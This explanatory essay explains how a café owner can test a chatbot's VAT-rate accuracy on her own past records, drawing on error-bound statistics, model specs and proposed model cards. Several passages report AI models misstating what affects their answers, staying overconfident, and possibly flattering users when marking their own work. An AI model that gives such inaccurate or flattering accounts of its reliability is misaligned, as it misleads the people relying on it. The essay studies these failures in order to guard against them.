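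Models can also be wrong about what affects their answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which two models replied that an edit to a question would not change their answer, although it changed the answer from 623 to 622. An owner who asks a model whether it matters that she left out a supplier's country could get similar false reassurance.

### What developers ask of their models

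OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. The detailed answer to the café owner resembles this. But the model can choose VAT rates, although it makes more mistakes there, and a rule about impossible instructions doesn't obviously cover that.

OpenAI went further in August, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The change may be small, since Mowshowitz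 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses the conduct of a good professional as a model for Claude, including knowing the limits of one's expertise and being honest about one's confidence in a conclusion. It also warns against flattery. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that it is fine for Claude "to say something that's hard to hear". For example, Claude might tell the café owner that her records are too muddled for anyone to prepare a return from them.

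Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested this, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's, with a lower score on the rule about regulated advice in fields such as law and finance. Both models are now old, and the averages cover every rule, not only those about limits.

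A developer can train a model not to overstate how accurately it can describe itself, but that would solve only part of the problem. If the model confuses hot food with cold and nothing in it registers the confusion, even an honest answer will leave that out.

### Testing on past records

The café owner can check the chatbot's VAT rates against those her accountant chose for past purchases and sales, without relying on the chatbot's assessment of its own reliability. These records are private, so unlike a public benchmark, they are unlikely to have been in the model's training text.

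The test should cover one narrow task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance, which varied widely even between tasks based on the same data. Doing well at reading invoices is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose the right VAT rates.

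A chatbot can do much of the preparation, such as suggesting kinds of transaction to include, laying out the list and writing a spreadsheet formula that compares two columns. The owner should remove the accountant's answers, paste the list into a new conversation and mark the results with the spreadsheet, so that the chatbot neither sees the answers nor judges its own work. She also needs answers that somebody has checked, because a return that the tax office never questioned may still be wrong.

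The earlier rule of dividing three by the length of a clean run comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − r) to the power of n. The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 results without an error, the true rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. Any errors raise the limit:

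| Errors found | After 30 trials | After 100 trials | After 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 24% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

These limits apply only to work like the sample. A random 30 lines from the café's return would include about three unusual ones, and the chatbot would get all 30 right about a third of the time, even though it fails on 30% of unusual lines. If the owner instead collected ten unusual lines from several past quarters, the chance of the chatbot getting them all right would be under 3%. Her list should include items she finds difficult and items that models tend to get wrong, such as photographed receipts, because these are often different.

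The owner should keep the results for routine and unusual lines separate. Three errors in ten unusual lines and none in 30 routine ones give an error rate of 7.5% across the 40 lines, but unusual lines are only a tenth of her normal return, so the overall rate there would be nearer 3%. The separate results are more useful to her than either average because they show her which lines to check.

How many trials she needs depends on what an error costs. As in the email example, she can stop checking once the error rate is below the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. The costs here are invented:

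| Job | Missed error costs | Check costs | Stop checking below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 50p | £1 | Any rate | None |
| Customer replies | £40 | £1 | 2.5% | 120 |
| VAT rate on one line | £30 | 30p | 1% | 300 |
| Allergen label | £100,000 | £2 | 0.002% | 150,000 |

No café can test 150,000 labels, so somebody has to check every label the chatbot drafts, however well it did in the trial. A chatbot that misses the anchovies in Worcestershire sauce could put a customer with a fish allergy in hospital. A test of 30 labels still helps the owner decide whether the chatbot's drafts are worth starting from.

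Good tools can also fail this standard. At these costs, a chatbot that gets 0.5% of lines wrong is good enough to leave unchecked, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 lines without an error. Where mistakes are cheap to correct, an owner can reasonably accept less than 95% confidence.

Telling a model how its earlier tasks turned out may also help. In the experiment with paid jobs, some models became more selective after seeing their own failures, but they remained overconfident, and others barely changed. This feedback may not be enough for a model to predict its own behaviour in finer detail. Blandfort and Pawar gave a model and an outside model the same record of the first model's past behaviour, and the outside model predicted the first model's behaviour better (0.28 against 0.19).

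### Simpler signals

An owner then has to act on the result, and more detail doesn't always help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

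People who saw only whether the score was above 50% made the most accurate decisions, 4 percentage points better than those who saw the full score and 6 points better than those without AI. They also took about 7% less time than those who saw the full score. People shown other cut-offs did worse, so simplifying the score helped only with the right cut-off.

Hiding information can help because people misread it. A cautious loan officer might reject an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, although approval is the better choice when a wrong approval and a wrong rejection cost the same. If she sees only that the chance is above 50%, she can't tell that applicant from those with an 80% or 90% chance, whom she would approve anyway, so she approves them all.

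The earlier figures give two cut-offs for customer emails, so a tool could show just "write it yourself", "check" or "send". It would need an estimate of what a mistake costs the owner and an accurate score. The need for accuracy is a reason to base the labels on test results instead of the model's own forecast.

The loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't already have, so they lost little by following it. But an owner may know something the model doesn't, such as that a particular customer always pays late. A bare "send" gives her no way to weigh that against the model's confidence, so she should be able to see the detail when she wants it.

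### What a model card could tell her

Most owners would prefer somebody else to do the testing. In June 2026, the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) called for information sheets, or "model cards", which could report the results if they covered accuracy. According to Clark (2026) in *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*, providers would have to disclose where they store a firm's data, whether they train models on it, who owns the output and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The FSB told CLH News that some providers already publish this, but not always consistently or where owners can easily find it. The FSB's report is called *The Confidence Code*, according to HR Grapevine's *Burnham Government's AI reset must build trust among small firms, FSB says*.

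There is a practical reason why the FSB's list might leave out accuracy. A provider can usually state where it keeps data in one line that is true for every customer, but accuracy differs from job to job. A card would therefore need an entry for each common job, perhaps like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Choosing VAT rates for a café |
| Sample | 800 routine lines and 200 unusual ones |
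| Errors | 4 routine, 58 unusual |
| Doubt expressed | On 40 of the 62 errors and 90 of the 938 right answers |
| Tested by | An independent accountant |
| Model and date | Exact version, November 2026 |

The café owner could see from this that the chatbot is wrong on 0.5% of routine lines and 29% of unusual ones. Its expressions of doubt are useful, but it expresses no doubt about roughly a third of its errors. She could not learn any of this from a single accuracy figure of 93.8%.

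Providers would prefer to choose jobs their models do well, so an independent body could choose them instead. It could publish its method but keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Because models tend to do badly on the same subjects, a card for one model would also give a rough idea of where to be careful with another. In a separate suggestion to the Business and Trade Committee, Paul Wilson of the FSB proposed a "responsible AI essentials programme" modelled on the government's Cyber Essentials scheme for basic security. That programme could easily include a short test on a firm's own records.

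### What could go wrong

AI companies earn money when people use their products, so they have a reason to let a model overstate what it can do. This incentive is probably strongest when customers pay by use, because a café then pays more to hand over its whole VAT return than to hand over half. With a flat monthly fee, the provider gains little from the extra work and may lose the customer after a bad return. Published rules help because outsiders can compare them with what the models do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public rules give people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve".

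Flattery could affect the test. A chatbot that marks its own answers might accept an answer that is close but wrong, or reassure the owner that three errors are nothing to worry about. Marking the answers with a spreadsheet avoids the first problem, and writing down the acceptable number of errors beforehand makes the owner less likely to be swayed by the second.

The more serious objection is that owners won't run tests at all. Only about half of the AI-using firms in the Australian survey checked output before it affected customers, and a formal trial is more work. But checking 30 lines takes half an hour and is enough to expose a bad tool. A chatbot that gets 20% of lines wrong would get all 30 right only about once in 800 tests. Short tests are much better at ruling out poor tools than at proving good ones, but a small firm mostly needs to avoid the poor ones.

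Test results also go out of date when the provider changes the model, which it may do without telling the café owner. Repeating the test takes less work than running it the first time because she still has the questions, the answers and the spreadsheet. She could rerun it at the start of each quarter, before the new return. She should use a fresh conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, because otherwise last quarter's corrections may affect its answers.
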